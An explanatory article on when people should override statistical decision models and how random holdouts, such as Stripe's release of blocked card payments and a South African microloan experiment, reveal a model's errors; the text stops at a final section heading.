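# Human judgement in algorithmic decisions: when to override a model and how holdout tests find its errors

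## How a score becomes a decision and what a holdout can test

Lenders, payment processors, benefit offices, courts, employers and hospitals start many decisions about individuals with a score from a statistical model. The model uses the organisation's records on a case, such as an applicant's income and past debts, to estimate how the case will turn out. The score is usually a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will default or a defendant will miss a court date. The organisation then acts on the score, though in many settings an employee can override the model's recommendation. Researchers study which questions people must decide because no model can, how an organisation can find out where its model goes wrong, and whether people who override a model make better or worse decisions than the model would.

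A customer tries to spend $150 on shoes in an online shop, and the card processor uses a model to check the payment for fraud. The model receives the amount, the country, the age of the account and the number of purchases in the last hour, and returns a score of 0.15, meaning an estimated 15 percent probability of fraud. The processor has chosen a threshold, the score at which it starts blocking payments. It would allow this payment with a threshold of 0.2 and block it with a threshold of 0.1. An analyst who reviews the case may still override the model by deciding against its recommendation.

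The decision can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a case that the model flags or rejects but that would have turned out well, here a genuine customer who cannot buy the shoes. A false negative is a case that the model passes but that turns out badly, here a thief with a stolen card number. ("Positive" means that the model detected a problem, as in a medical test.) Lowering the threshold catches more thieves but turns away more customers. Unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly, no threshold eliminates both errors.

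### Where the threshold comes from

Let p be the probability that a case turns out badly. Let C_FP be the cost of rejecting a case that would have turned out well, and C_FN the cost of accepting one that turns out badly, each measured against the right decision for that case. Rejecting does harm only if the case was good, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Accepting does harm only if the case was bad, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Rejecting is cheaper when

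(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN.

Collecting the terms in p gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the rule is to reject when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Elkan set out this rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), but the rule is older. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) derives it for a doctor deciding whether to treat and calls it a standard result of Bayes decision theory.

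If a wrong block costs the processor $20 and a missed fraud costs $80, the threshold is 20 / (20 + 80), or 0.2. The payment for the shoes scored 0.15, so blocking it has an expected cost of 0.85 × $20 = $17 and passing it has an expected cost of 0.15 × $80 = $12. The processor should pass it. If a missed fraud costs $180 instead, the threshold drops to 20 / (20 + 180), or 0.1. Passing the payment then has an expected cost of $27, compared with $17 for blocking it, so the processor should block it even though the score is still 0.15.

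The processor can work out from past transactions how much money an average fraud loses, but not how much weight to give a customer's embarrassment at a till, or whether the shop's lost sale is its concern. Elkan notes that costs need not be money; they can be wasted time or the severity of an illness. In a bail case, somebody has to weigh a month in jail for a defendant who would have come back to court against a crime by a defendant who would not, and court records can't determine how the two compare. Somebody must also choose how the errors should fall across different groups of people, and the common measures of fairness conflict with one another.

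The costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, refusing a genuine payment costs $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving a genuine one earns 2 percent of it. With those figures, the rule gives a threshold of about 0.34 for a $20 purchase, 0.15 for a $100 purchase and a little under 0.04 for a $1,000 purchase. So it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is very probably genuine.

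Such costs are easy to get wrong. A well-known set of German loan data comes with a table that assigns a cost of 5 to approving a borrower who defaults, 1 to denying a borrower who would have repaid, and 0 to correct decisions. Elkan argues that both kinds of denial must have the same cost, because no money moves when a loan is denied. The lost profit of 1 should instead be counted as a gain on each approved loan that is repaid. Suppose a bank has one customer of each of the four types. It loses 5 and gains 1, so it ends up 4 down. With four customers who borrow and repay, it ends up 4 ahead, a difference of 8, but the published table makes the difference 6. The mistake therefore distorts the estimate of how much a policy earns or loses, which is usually the figure a manager wants from a test. The threshold for denying a loan is a one-sixth probability of default under either accounting,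 because it depends only on the difference in cost between the wrong and the right decision for each kind of borrower.

A team that judges a model by its accuracy, the share of cases it classifies correctly, treats both kinds of error as equally bad, even if the team never discusses how bad each one is. This puts the threshold at 0.5. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) object that in criminal sentencing this equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and accuracy was the most common metric at two of the three. Sometimes capacity sets the threshold instead. An office with staff for 500 investigations a month takes the 500 highest scores, so its threshold depends on an earlier decision about how many staff to employ.

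All of this assumes that the score is calibrated, meaning that about one in five cases scored 0.2 turn out badly. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), calibration is useful in practice because users then know how to move the threshold when the costs or the mix of cases change. An uncalibrated score can mislead badly. Because fraud is rare, developers may train a model on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments, then use it where the base rate (the share of all cases that would turn out badly) is 1 percent. Elkan derives the correction from Bayes' rule, assuming that fraudulent and genuine payments each look as they did in training. Here the correction divides the odds by 99, so a score of 0.9, or odds of nine to one, becomes odds of one to eleven, a probability of about 8 percent. A processor with a threshold of 0.2 should let that payment through.

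### Outcomes that nobody sees

To check whether its scores are accurate, an organisation has to compare them with outcomes, but its own decisions prevent it from observing many of those outcomes. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, approves the 7,000 that score below 0.2 and rejects the other 3,000. A year later, 350 borrowers have defaulted. These are its false negatives, which it can count, but it cannot count its false positives, the rejected applicants who would have repaid, because it never lent to them. Its records would be the same whether 1,500 or 2,900 of the 3,000 rejected applicants would have repaid.

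Researchers call this gap selective labels, meaning that outcomes appear in the data only for the cases that someone accepted, released or examined. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives bail and hiring as further examples. A court must release a defendant to learn whether they return, and an employer sees job performance only for the people it hired. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes more generally that the data available for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve.

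Which error goes uncounted depends on the setting. A tax office that audits only the returns its model flags has the opposite problem from the lender. It learns which flagged returns were in order, so it can count its false positives, but it never audits the returns the model passed and cannot count the fraudulent ones among them.

If the lender trains its next model on the 7,000 approved loans, the gap will persist, because that model will also lack information about everybody else. Wei reports a result by Kilbertus and colleagues that a fixed cut-off on a model's score may keep later policies worse than they need to be, whereas a policy that accepts some applicants at random can produce the data needed to find the best one.

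### Three kinds of holdout

An organisation can get the missing information from a holdout, a random sample of live cases that it exempts from the model's usual decision so that it can compare the outcomes. Machine learning uses a similar term, "held-out" data, for the part of a historical dataset that developers keep back during training and use afterwards to test how well the model predicts unfamiliar cases. This test can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training examples. But the lender approved all the loans in its held-out data, so they can't show whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A live holdout can provide outcomes missing from the records because it changes what happens to real people.

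To find false positives, the lender needs a random acceptance sample, in which it approves some applicants whom the model would reject. Suppose it approves 300 of the 3,000 at random and 90 of them default. Then 70 percent of the sample were false positives, and about 2,100 of the 3,000 rejected applicants would probably have repaid. Rejecting the group as a whole is still consistent with the lender's threshold of 0.2, because the sample's default rate of 30 percent is well above 20 percent. With that threshold, the lender has accepted that, at the margin, it will turn away four good borrowers to avoid one bad one. The model may still be wrong about a narrower range of scores. If applicants who scored between 0.2 and 0.3 default only 10 percent of the time, the model overstates their risk and the lender is losing money by refusing them.

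How much of this the lender can learn depends on sample size. With 300 loans, the plausible range for the default rate runs from about 25 to 35 percent. With 30 loans and 9 defaults, it would run from roughly 14 to 46 percent, too wide to show whether rejecting these people was right on average. Organisations often sample a smaller share of risky cases than of safe ones to save money, and analysts then have to weight the results.

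Wei works out how long to keep experimenting in a deliberately simple case, where members of the population cannot be told apart and only their success rate is unknown. If the decision-maker discounts the future, the best policy does not use random acceptance. It accepts everyone at first, even when the estimated success rate is somewhat below break-even, because each acceptance provides evidence about the true rate. It becomes stricter as evidence accumulates, and once acceptances stop, the decision-maker learns nothing more. If the decision-maker cares only about the average result over an unlimited future, the best policy never stops accepting people entirely. Real applicants differ in recorded ways, so the result is more useful for understanding the reasoning than for setting a policy. It suggests that the case for permanent random acceptance depends on how much the organisation values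 later decisions.

The tax office can address its blind spot with a random control sample, in which inspectors examine randomly chosen returns as well as flagged ones. Suppose the model flags 5,000 of 100,000 returns and inspectors find errors in 1,000 of them, a hit rate of 20 percent. The flagged cases alone can't show how common errors are overall or how many the model misses. If inspectors also check 2,000 returns chosen at random from all 100,000 and find errors in 60, the base rate is about 3 percent, so flagging finds errors at nearly seven times the rate of random selection. That base rate also implies about 3,000 wrong returns in total, of which the model misses around two thirds, the false negatives.

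Neither design shows whether the organisation is better off with the model than without it. To find out, the organisation needs a model-off group, a random set of cases that people decide without seeing the model's output while colleagues decide the rest with the score. The difference in outcomes is the effect of using the model at all, including any change in how people work when they see the score. They may rely on it too heavily, ignore it, or spend their time on different cases. The comparison does not sort individual decisions into false positives and false negatives, because a judge without a score still detains some defendants, and nobody learns what those defendants would have done if released.

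Each design has a drawback. The lender makes loans it expects to lose money on, and the tax office uses inspectors' time on honest taxpayers. People in a model-off group may get worse decisions than they would have with the model, or better ones, and the organisation runs the test to find out which.

### What a person can add to a score

People override models for very different reasons, one of which is disagreement about the goal. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) stress that developers must first choose what to predict and how the prediction should affect the decision, and that a model can then hide those choices behind an appearance of objectivity. They imagine a state that drops its minimum driving age and issues licences according to each applicant's predicted accident risk. Because accidents are rare, the developers predict speeding violations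 instead. Neighbourhood and wealth turn out to predict risk, and families start moving house to improve their children's scores. Making the model more accurate would not settle whether the state wants a licensing system with these effects.

Models often predict a stand-in for what matters to the decision. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need and loan default as a stand-in for creditworthiness. A doctor who overrules a model that predicts cost may be judging the patient's need rather than disputing the predicted cost. Other disagreements are about the threshold. *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) says the differences between doctors' diagnoses and those of statistical rules are probably due to different thresholds, and that the better method for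 a given condition depends on the benefits and harms of true and false positives. If an analyst blocks payments at 0.1 because missed fraud seems to cost more than the official figure, that disagreement should be settled by setting one threshold for everyone. Settling it through overrides would make a customer's treatment depend on which analyst handles the case.

Private information consists of facts available to the person but not to the model. Guerdan and colleagues mention a physician with real-time test results that are missing from the medical records, and a social worker who has heard about the family's circumstances by phone. Overriding the model in a single case makes sense here because the fact concerns only that case.

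A person may also notice that the model has broken down. If a software update starts recording every missing income as zero, thousands of applicants will appear to have no income. A loan officer who has just read a surgeon's payslip can spot the error without any special insight into the surgeon's character. Reporting the fault, rather than only correcting the surgeon's file, helps every affected applicant.

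A log of overrides will mix these motives unless staff record their reasons. It also has the selective-labels gap. The lender eventually learns whether an officer was right to approve someone the model would reject, but never learns whether the officer was right to reject someone the model would approve. Researchers on bail have partly worked around this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, a technique called contraction.

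### Clinical and statistical prediction

The question of when to overrule a formula is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published the sociologist Ernest Burgess's study of 3,000 released prisoners. Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the nature of the crime and the length of the sentence, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. When two of them predicted success, they were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the count. The psychiatrists also left an unknown number of doubtful cases undecided, while the count covered everyone.

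The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered this and similar studies in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of combining facts that have already been collected. In the clinical method a person combines them in their head, while the statistical method uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation or a table, that always gives the same answer for the same facts. According to Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, there were 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one judges relevance, and the statistical predictions were about equal or superior to the clinical ones in all but one. Grove and Meehl later withdrew that exception in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), because that study's statistics were inflated and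 it should have counted as a tie.

One case in the book suggests why. Skilled readers of interview records rated clients on several fairly specific factors. In a fresh sample of 47 clients, a crude index built from those ratings correlated at 0.52 with later progress. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their forecasts had no validity and they did not agree with each other. The readers could perceive the relevant facts, but they needed a formula to combine them into a valid prediction.

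Meehl's 1954 book was more cautious than its reputation implies. Nearly all the studies it reviewed predicted success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and Meehl often could not tell how skilled the clinicians were. A much larger meta-analysis, which Grove, Zald, Lebow, Snitz and Nelson published in 2000, covered 136 studies and 617 comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcies. In an earlier summary of it, Grove and Meehl counted 64 studies in which the formula was clearly better, 64 in which formula and clinician were about equal, and 8 in which the clinician was clearly better. They treated a difference as clear if it was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. The eight exceptions had no field or profession in common, and training and experience made little difference to how clinicians fared against the formula.

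In most of these studies, the clinicians had all the formula's inputs and private information as well, but on average they did no better than the formula. This is the hardest finding to reconcile with the argument that overrides are justified because people have information that models lack.

Meehl allowed for an exception. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that the professor has just broken a leg. You would be right to ignore the formula. A broken leg is rare, so the formula's makers had no reason to include it, but it is also easy to verify, and nobody disputes that it makes the trip unlikely. Most of a caseworker's reasons for doubting a score lack at least one of those qualities. An applicant's confident manner, for example, is neither rare nor decisive. A caseworker who overrules the formula because of it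 will do so often, and the studies suggest that this will usually make the decision worse.

Grove and Meehl were impatient with the reply that a sensible professional uses both judgement and a formula, since somebody still has to choose when the two disagree about an individual. The meta-analysis doesn't settle whether it helps to give people the formula's answer and let them adjust it, because it mainly compares judgement with formulas. It also measures predictive accuracy, which doesn't account for some errors doing more harm than others. Meehl's book includes an early test in which fourteen counsellors interviewed 543 college freshmen and forecast their first-year grades. Eleven of the fourteen were less accurate than an equation with two variables. Counsellors who knew the equation's prediction before making their own tended to be less accurate than if they had simply copied it, though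 that result was only borderline significant. The weakest forecasters gained the most from the equation, and did as well as the best when they were allowed to consult it.

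## Card payments: letting a few blocked charges through

Comparisons like Meehl's need an outcome for every case, but a card processor has no outcomes for the payments it blocks. More than a decade ago, this gap caused problems for Stripe, which handles online payments for other businesses. To remedy this, Stripe let through a random sample of the payments it would normally block.

Stripe trains its models to predict which payments cardholders will later dispute as fraudulent. For example, a thief buys a stolen card number, uses it to order a television and resells the television. Weeks later the cardholder notices the charge and disputes it. The bank takes the money back, and the shop loses both the payment and the television.

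### A new model that missed old fraud

Michael Manapat, an engineering manager at Stripe, described the problem and the remedy in a 2015 talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, and gave a fuller account under the same title in 2018. At the end of 2013, the team trained a model on payments from January to September and validated it on payments from October. They left out November and December because many disputes had not yet come in. The results looked good, and Stripe began to block every payment that scored above 50 out of 100.

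A year later the team repeated the procedure on data from 2014, with the same input variables and the same algorithm. This time the model did much worse in validation, and spot checks and customers' complaints suggested that it did worse still in production. Manapat says that fraudsters do change their methods, but that this was not the reason for such a dramatic drop.

The first model caused this by blocking the fraud it was good at recognising throughout 2014. A blocked payment never leads to a dispute, so the team had no outcome for it and left it out of the training data. The fraud left in the data was mostly fraud that the first model had missed. The second model learned to detect that, and once it replaced the first, the older kinds of fraud could get through again. The validation payments had passed through the same filter, so testing on them gave too little warning of the problem.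 In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, a 2018 talk on Stripe's system, Senthil Nathan says that models retrained in this way would "forget" how to detect the missing fraud.

To evaluate the model, change its threshold or train a replacement, the team needed to estimate what payments would look like if Stripe blocked none of them.

### Releasing one blocked charge in twenty

The simplest way to get that estimate is to let each charge that scores above 50 through with a probability of 5 percent. Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented figures. Of a million charges, 900,000 score below 50. Stripe allows them all, and 10,000 are fraudulent. The other 100,000 score above 50. Stripe releases 5,000 of these at random, of which 4,000 are fraudulent and 1,000 are legitimate. It never learns the outcomes of the 95,000 it blocks.

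A model's precision is the share of the charges it would block that are fraudulent. Stripe chose the 5,000 charges at random, so they are representative of the 100,000, and precision is about 4,000 / 5,000, or 80 percent. The other 20 percent are false positives.

Recall is the share of all fraud that the model would block. It is harder to calculate because Stripe sees the outcome of every charge that scores below 50 but only one in twenty above that. Weighting each charge by the inverse of its probability of getting through corrects for this, a method called inverse-probability weighting. A released charge counts 1 / 0.05 = 20 times, once for itself and 19 times for similar charges that Stripe blocked. A charge that scored below 50 counts once. The 4,000 released frauds therefore represent 80,000, and adding the 10,000 below the threshold gives a total of 90,000. Recall is 80,000 / 90,000,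 or 89 percent. Without the weights, it would appear to be only 4,000 / 14,000, or 29 percent.

The team also uses the weights to correct the training data. It trains the next model only on charges that went through, but counts each released charge 20 times, so that the kinds of fraud the old model caught make up their proper share of the data. Manapat credits the idea to a paper from Microsoft and Facebook on advertising, where a website can learn whether people click on an ad only if it chooses to show that ad.

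### What the sample costs

Suppose a processor's model picks out 10,000 charges to block, and the processor releases 500 of them at random. Two months later cardholders have disputed 400, and the other 100 appear to be legitimate. About 20 percent of the model's blocks are therefore wrong. For a share p in a random sample of n charges, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

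With p = 0.2 and n = 500, this comes to 3.5 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 16.5 and 23.5 percent.

If each fraud costs $80 and each wrong block $20, as in the earlier shoe example, the 400 released frauds cost $32,000. Allowing the 100 genuine purchases saves $2,000, so the processor pays a net $30,000 to estimate one percentage, with its margin of error. Halving that margin would take four times as many charges and four times the loss, because the margin shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of charges.

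| Charges released | Expected frauds | Loss at $80 per fraud | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 100 | $8,000 | ±7.0 points |
| 500 | 400 | $32,000 | ±3.5 points |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | $128,000 | ±1.8 points |

A narrower margin is worth the money only if the processor has a use for it. Under the threshold rule, blocking saves money at these costs when more than 20 percent of the charges are fraudulent. Here about 80 percent are, so even the smallest sample in the table is enough to show that blocking the group as a whole is right. A larger sample is useful for more specific questions, such as whether the processor should block the charges just above its threshold.

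### Releasing fewer of the riskiest charges

Releasing a uniform 5 percent of blocked charges is a poor way to answer that question, because it spends much of the money on charges that are almost certainly fraudulent. More information about charges that score 99 would change very little, since nobody is considering allowing them. Manapat therefore recommends lowering the probability of release as the score rises, from its highest value just above the threshold to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 for the top scores.

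In the example, suppose that 4,000 of the 10,000 blocked charges score between 50 and 70, and that 40 percent of these are legitimate. Of the 6,000 with higher scores, only 400 are legitimate. If the processor releases 5 percent of all blocked charges, it lets through 200 from the lower group and 300 from the higher one, including 400 frauds, 280 of them from the higher group. If it instead releases 14 percent of the lower group and 1 percent of the higher, it lets through slightly fewer frauds, 392. It also observes 560 charges near the threshold rather than 200, which shrinks the margin of error for that group from about 7 points to 4. But only 60 charges now represent the higher group, so the margin for all 10,000 blocks widens from 3.5 points to about 4.

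When the probabilities vary, each charge needs its own weight. The processor therefore has to log the probability when it makes the decision, along with the score, what the model alone would have done and what happened. Manapat's slides give a log of six payments, shown here in order of score.

| Score | Probability of going through | Action | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Allowed | Legitimate | 1 |
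| 45 | 1 | Allowed | Fraud | 1 |
| 55 | 0.30 | Blocked | Unknown | – |
| 60 | 0.25 | Released | Legitimate | 4 |
| 65 | 0.20 | Released | Fraud | 5 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | Blocked | Unknown | – |

With a threshold of 50, the observed charges above it have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 5/9, or 56 percent. The total weight of fraud in the log is 6, so recall is 5/6, or 83 percent. An analyst can try a threshold of 62, even though Stripe has never used it. The legitimate charge at 60 would go through, which raises precision to 100 percent and leaves recall at 83 percent. A threshold of 40 gives a precision of 60 percent and a recall of 100 percent. Six payments are far too few to act on, but with millions of rows an analyst can use the same calculations to evaluate any number of thresholds, or new models that rescore the logged charges. An A/B test, which splits live traffic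 between two models, compares only those two.

When Stripe began tracking precision and recall over a rolling 90 days, the estimates fluctuated because some charges had been released with very small probabilities. A charge released with a probability of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 charges, so a single one entering or leaving the window could change the result substantially. Releasing more high-scoring charges would steady the estimates but cost more. Manapat suggests using the bootstrap to measure how uncertain an estimate is. An analyst builds a new log of the same size by drawing rows at random from the original, putting each one back before drawing the next. The analyst then recalculates precision and recall, repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times and looks at how widely the results vary.

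The method also assumes that the logged events are independent, but a thief whose card fails will often try again. If every attempt has its own 5 percent chance of release, a thief who tries ten times has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one payment through. Manapat's answer is to randomise whole checkout sessions, so that all the attempts in a session go through or none do.

### What people still decide

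A risk team can calculate the margin of error it would get for a given loss, but somebody has to decide how much to lose. Manapat imagines a team that deliberately lets through $10,000 of fraud a month. At $80 per fraud, that allows 125 frauds, or about 156 released charges. One month of data then gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

Someone also has to decide who bears the loss when a released charge is fraudulent. Normally the merchant does, as Manapat noted in *Startup Machine Learning* in 2016, although what the charge reveals is useful to Stripe and to every other merchant on its network. *Transaction risk prevention*, a page of Stripe's current documentation, tells merchants that they are ultimately responsible for the payments they accept, including fraudulent ones. It also discloses that Stripe alters the reported risk score of a "small subset of payments" to measure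 its models and gather training data. It does not give the size of the subset or say who pays if this lets a fraudulent payment through. A merchant could reasonably object to funding an experiment on a payment it would otherwise have refused.

According to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, merchants can choose to favour protection, revenue or a balance of the two, or set their own threshold for payments likely to end in a fraudulent dispute. It makes sense to let merchants decide, because fraud costs some of them more than others. A shop loses the price of a television when a thief buys one with a stolen card, while a software company loses much less when a thief downloads a copy, so the software company can use a higher threshold. Merchants can also request 3D Secure, an additional identity check that usually makes the customer's bank liable for fraud, but the extra step may put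 off some genuine customers.

Merchants can also write their own rules, for example to block all payments from prepaid cards. Such a rule overrides the model for a whole class of payments. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* urges particular caution with allow rules, which overrule both Radar and the merchant's other rules. Merchants can test a proposed rule on their last six months of payments. But an allow rule would let through some payments that were blocked, and because of the selective-labels gap, the test can't show how many of those were fraudulent. Block rules are easier to test, because a merchant can apply one to 0 percent of matching payments, see how those payments turn out, and then try it on 5 percent.

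In manual review, an analyst looks at individual payments after they go through and may refund them. Stripe suggests review for groups of payments with mixed outcomes and says that human reviewers can generally identify risky payments with more confidence than the automated system. It offers no evidence for this, and the studies of clinical and statistical prediction give reason to doubt it where the reviewer has only the model's data. A merchant who has spoken to the customer is better placed to judge because they have information the model lacks. But if an analyst refunds a genuine payment as fraud, no later dispute can reveal the mistake, and Stripe uses these fraud reports to improve its models.

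### What Stripe reports about its errors

Stripe shows merchants an estimated false positive rate for their block rules, based on "experiments across the Stripe network". The altered scores serve a similar purpose. Stripe does not describe the experiments in enough detail for an outsider to tell how closely they follow Manapat's method.

Most of the figures Stripe advertised in 2025 and 2026 concern fraud caught rather than customers turned away. Stripe's *Stop fraud without stopping growth* claims an average reduction in fraud of 32 percent. It also says that one customer, the AI company Anthropic, had 83 percent fewer legitimate transactions blocked, but doesn't give the rate before or after. Stripe's *Reduce fraud without adding unnecessary friction at checkout* says that Radar blocked $110 billion of fraud in 2025. A blocked payment never leads to a dispute, so any such total depends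 on an estimate of how many of the blocked payments were fraudulent.

Stripe also reports that a new model raised its detection of card testing attacks on large businesses from 59 to 97 percent. In card testing, criminals make many small purchases to find out which stolen cards still work. Stripe's head of applied machine learning, Gautam Kedia, says the change caused no rise in false declines, according to WhiteSight's *Stripe's fraud detection and prevention system is secretly its best salesman*. Stripe's *Fraud prevention and risk management vendor RFP template*, a 2026 guide for companies choosing a fraud system, advises them to demand a false positive rate from production and to accept only a number, but it gives no such number for Radar's own blocking of payments.

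Stripe's *How we built it*, an older article from about 2023, does give an overall figure. In it, a Stripe engineer writes that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate payments, but doesn't explain how the company measured this. The same article puts fraud at roughly one payment in 1,000. A million payments would then include about 1,000 frauds and 999 wrongly blocked legitimate payments, so even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of its blocks would be mistakes. This calculation is rough because the article doesn't make clear whether its fraud figure includes blocked attempts. It still shows why a buyer should ask whether a company's error rate is a share of legitimate payments or a share of blocks. In Manapat's invented example, 20 percent of the blocks are wrong, but those mistakes affect only about 2 percent of legitimate charges. Even if half of all blocks were wrong, blocking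 could still be right under the threshold rule.

### Late disputes, missing disputes and new fraud

This kind of holdout relies on disputes to identify fraud, which can take two months to arrive. If analysts count too early, they will mistake some released frauds for legitimate charges and overstate the share of wrong blocks. But if they wait, their results will show how well the model handled fraud two months ago.

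Some fraud never leads to a dispute. Cardholders overlook charges, and Stripe notes that some card issuers resolve fraud internally without reporting it to the card network. Stripe now has a separate score intended to cover such cases. Suppose that 20 of the 100 released charges that looked legitimate in the earlier example were undisputed frauds. The true share of wrong blocks would be 16 percent, which is outside the estimated range of 16.5 to 23.5 percent. A larger sample would narrow the range without correcting the error. Customers who dispute purchases they made cause the opposite error.

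Fraudsters also respond to how much Stripe blocks. The released charges come from people who attempted fraud while Stripe was blocking most of what it detected. If Stripe raised its threshold, thieves might notice that more payments were succeeding and send more of them, and the sample can't be used to predict how many. Attacks can also start suddenly, and an estimate based on 90 days of payments, with disputes still arriving, would change too slowly to be useful during one. Stripe offers merchants a control that blocks more payments while it detects an attack and returns to the normal threshold afterwards.

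## Loans: approving applicants the lender had rejected

A card processor that lets a suspicious payment through wants to know only whether it was fraudulent. A lender that approves an applicant it would normally reject can learn whether they repay, but the loan may also help or harm the borrower, which a credit score does not estimate. A 2004 experiment at a South African lender examined both repayment and the loans' effects on borrowers.

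The lender was one of the country's largest microlenders and made small, unsecured loans to the working poor. Its standard loan for new customers lasted four months and cost 11.75 percent of the original amount each month, an annual percentage rate (APR) of about 200 percent. Someone who borrowed 1,000 rand paid four instalments of 367.50 rand, or 1,470 rand in total. A scoring model screened out the weakest applicants and recommended a decision on the rest, but branch staff made the final decision. They rejected half of all new applicants, and senior managers suspected the staff were too strict.

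*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes how the lender tested this suspicion at eight branches. Over two months, about 3,000 people applied for a first loan, and staff approved 1,405 of them in the usual way. Staff sorted the rest into 705 clear rejections, for reasons such as suspected fraud or very heavy debts, and 787 marginal ones. A computer picked 325 of the marginal applicants at random, and loan officers were told to approve them. The other 462 stayed rejected and were the control group. Applicants with better credit scores had a one-in-two chance of being picked and the others one in four, and the analysis allows for this difference.

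Management told staff to follow the computer's decisions. But branch managers' pay depended partly on how well loans performed, and the branches lent to only 172 (53 percent) of the applicants the computer had picked. About 2 percent of the control group got a loan.

### Jobs, hunger, stress and profit

Six to twelve months later, a firm that knew nothing about the experiment surveyed 626 of the 787 households. The four-month loans had fallen due by then, so the results did not simply reflect borrowed money that people still held.

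Applicants the computer picked were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than the control group. They were also 5.8 percentage points less likely to report hunger in the household during the previous month, which 14 percent of the whole sample reported. Their household earnings were higher, by about 16 percent of median income. The earnings result is less certain, because a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time if the loans had no effect (p = 0.06).

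All the applicants had proved they had a job when they applied, so the first result mostly concerns keeping work rather than finding it. Transport was the second most common use of the borrowed money, after paying off other debts, and Karlan and Zinman suggest that the loans helped people keep getting to work when something went wrong. However, when surveyors asked directly about leaving a job, the difference between the groups was only 2.8 points. The two estimates are statistically compatible, but the true effect on employment may be well below 11 points.

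Stress was about 8 percent higher among the applicants picked for reconsideration (p = 0.11). A software fault had removed the mental health questions from nearly half of the interviews, which made this result less precise. It is unclear whether women or men were harmed, because accounts of the trial differ. Karlan and Zinman found significant harm to mental health among women but not men. *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa*, a summary by the research network J-PAL that also draws on a separate article about the trial, reports no significant effect on women, and more stress but fewer symptoms of depression among men.

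Credit bureau records showed no sign that the loans had started a debt spiral. After one and two years, the applicants who had been picked were about 7 percentage points more likely than the others to have a credit score, and among people with a score, the two groups had similar scores.

The lender made an estimated profit of 201 rand, or $32, on each extra loan. Borrowers fully repaid 71.5 percent of these loans, compared with 76.4 percent of the loans that staff had approved in the usual way. The usual loans were also considerably more profitable. Karlan and Zinman call the exact profit figures speculative because they depend on assumptions about staff costs. The lender merged into a bank before it could apply the results.

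Under the threshold rule from the first section, a lender can profit even when more than a quarter of its borrowers fail to repay in full. A loan of 1,000 rand earns 470 rand if the borrower repays it. If defaulters paid back nothing, each would cost the lender 1,000 rand, so the lender should refuse applicants whose probability of default exceeds 470 / (470 + 1,000), or 32 percent. The actual default rate was 28.5 percent, and any instalments that defaulters did pay raise the threshold. At an APR of 20 percent, the same loan would earn about 42 rand and the threshold would be only 4 percent. A bank charging that rate would have been right to refuse these applicants, so whether someone is creditworthy depends partly on the price of the loan.

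### Why the comparison is by assignment

The survey results compare everyone the computer picked with everyone it did not, even though nearly half of the first group never received a loan. Branch staff chose the 172 borrowers, presumably because they looked safer, and safer applicants may do better with or without a loan. Comparing those borrowers with the applicants who stayed rejected could therefore overstate the benefit of the loans.

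In a hypothetical example, each group has 100 people, 50 with steady jobs and 50 with insecure ones. A year later, 90 percent of the steady workers and 70 percent of the insecure ones are still employed, whether or not they borrowed. If staff lent only to the steady workers in the treatment group, 90 percent of borrowers would be employed, compared with 80 percent of the control group, and the loans would seem to have saved jobs when they had no effect. Comparing everyone in the two groups as the computer assigned them, which statisticians call an intention-to-treat comparison, gives 80 percent in each and correctly shows no effect.

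The difference in outcomes between the groups understates the effect on actual borrowers, because it averages them with people who got no loan. An analyst can correct for this by dividing that difference by the gap in the share of each group that received loans, here about one half. This assumes that being picked did not affect anyone who didn't then get a loan. The 11-point effect on employment becomes roughly 22 points for the borrowers. Such a large effect from a typical loan of $127 is another reason to treat the employment figure with caution.

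The experiment can't show how the 705 clear rejections would have fared, because none of them had any chance of approval. Stripe's method of weighting each case by the inverse of its probability of acceptance doesn't work when that probability is zero. Staff overrode 153 of the computer's 325 instructions to approve an applicant. The experiment also can't show whether those refusals were right, because the lender never saw whether the applicants would have repaid.

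### Different results in Manila and Nigeria

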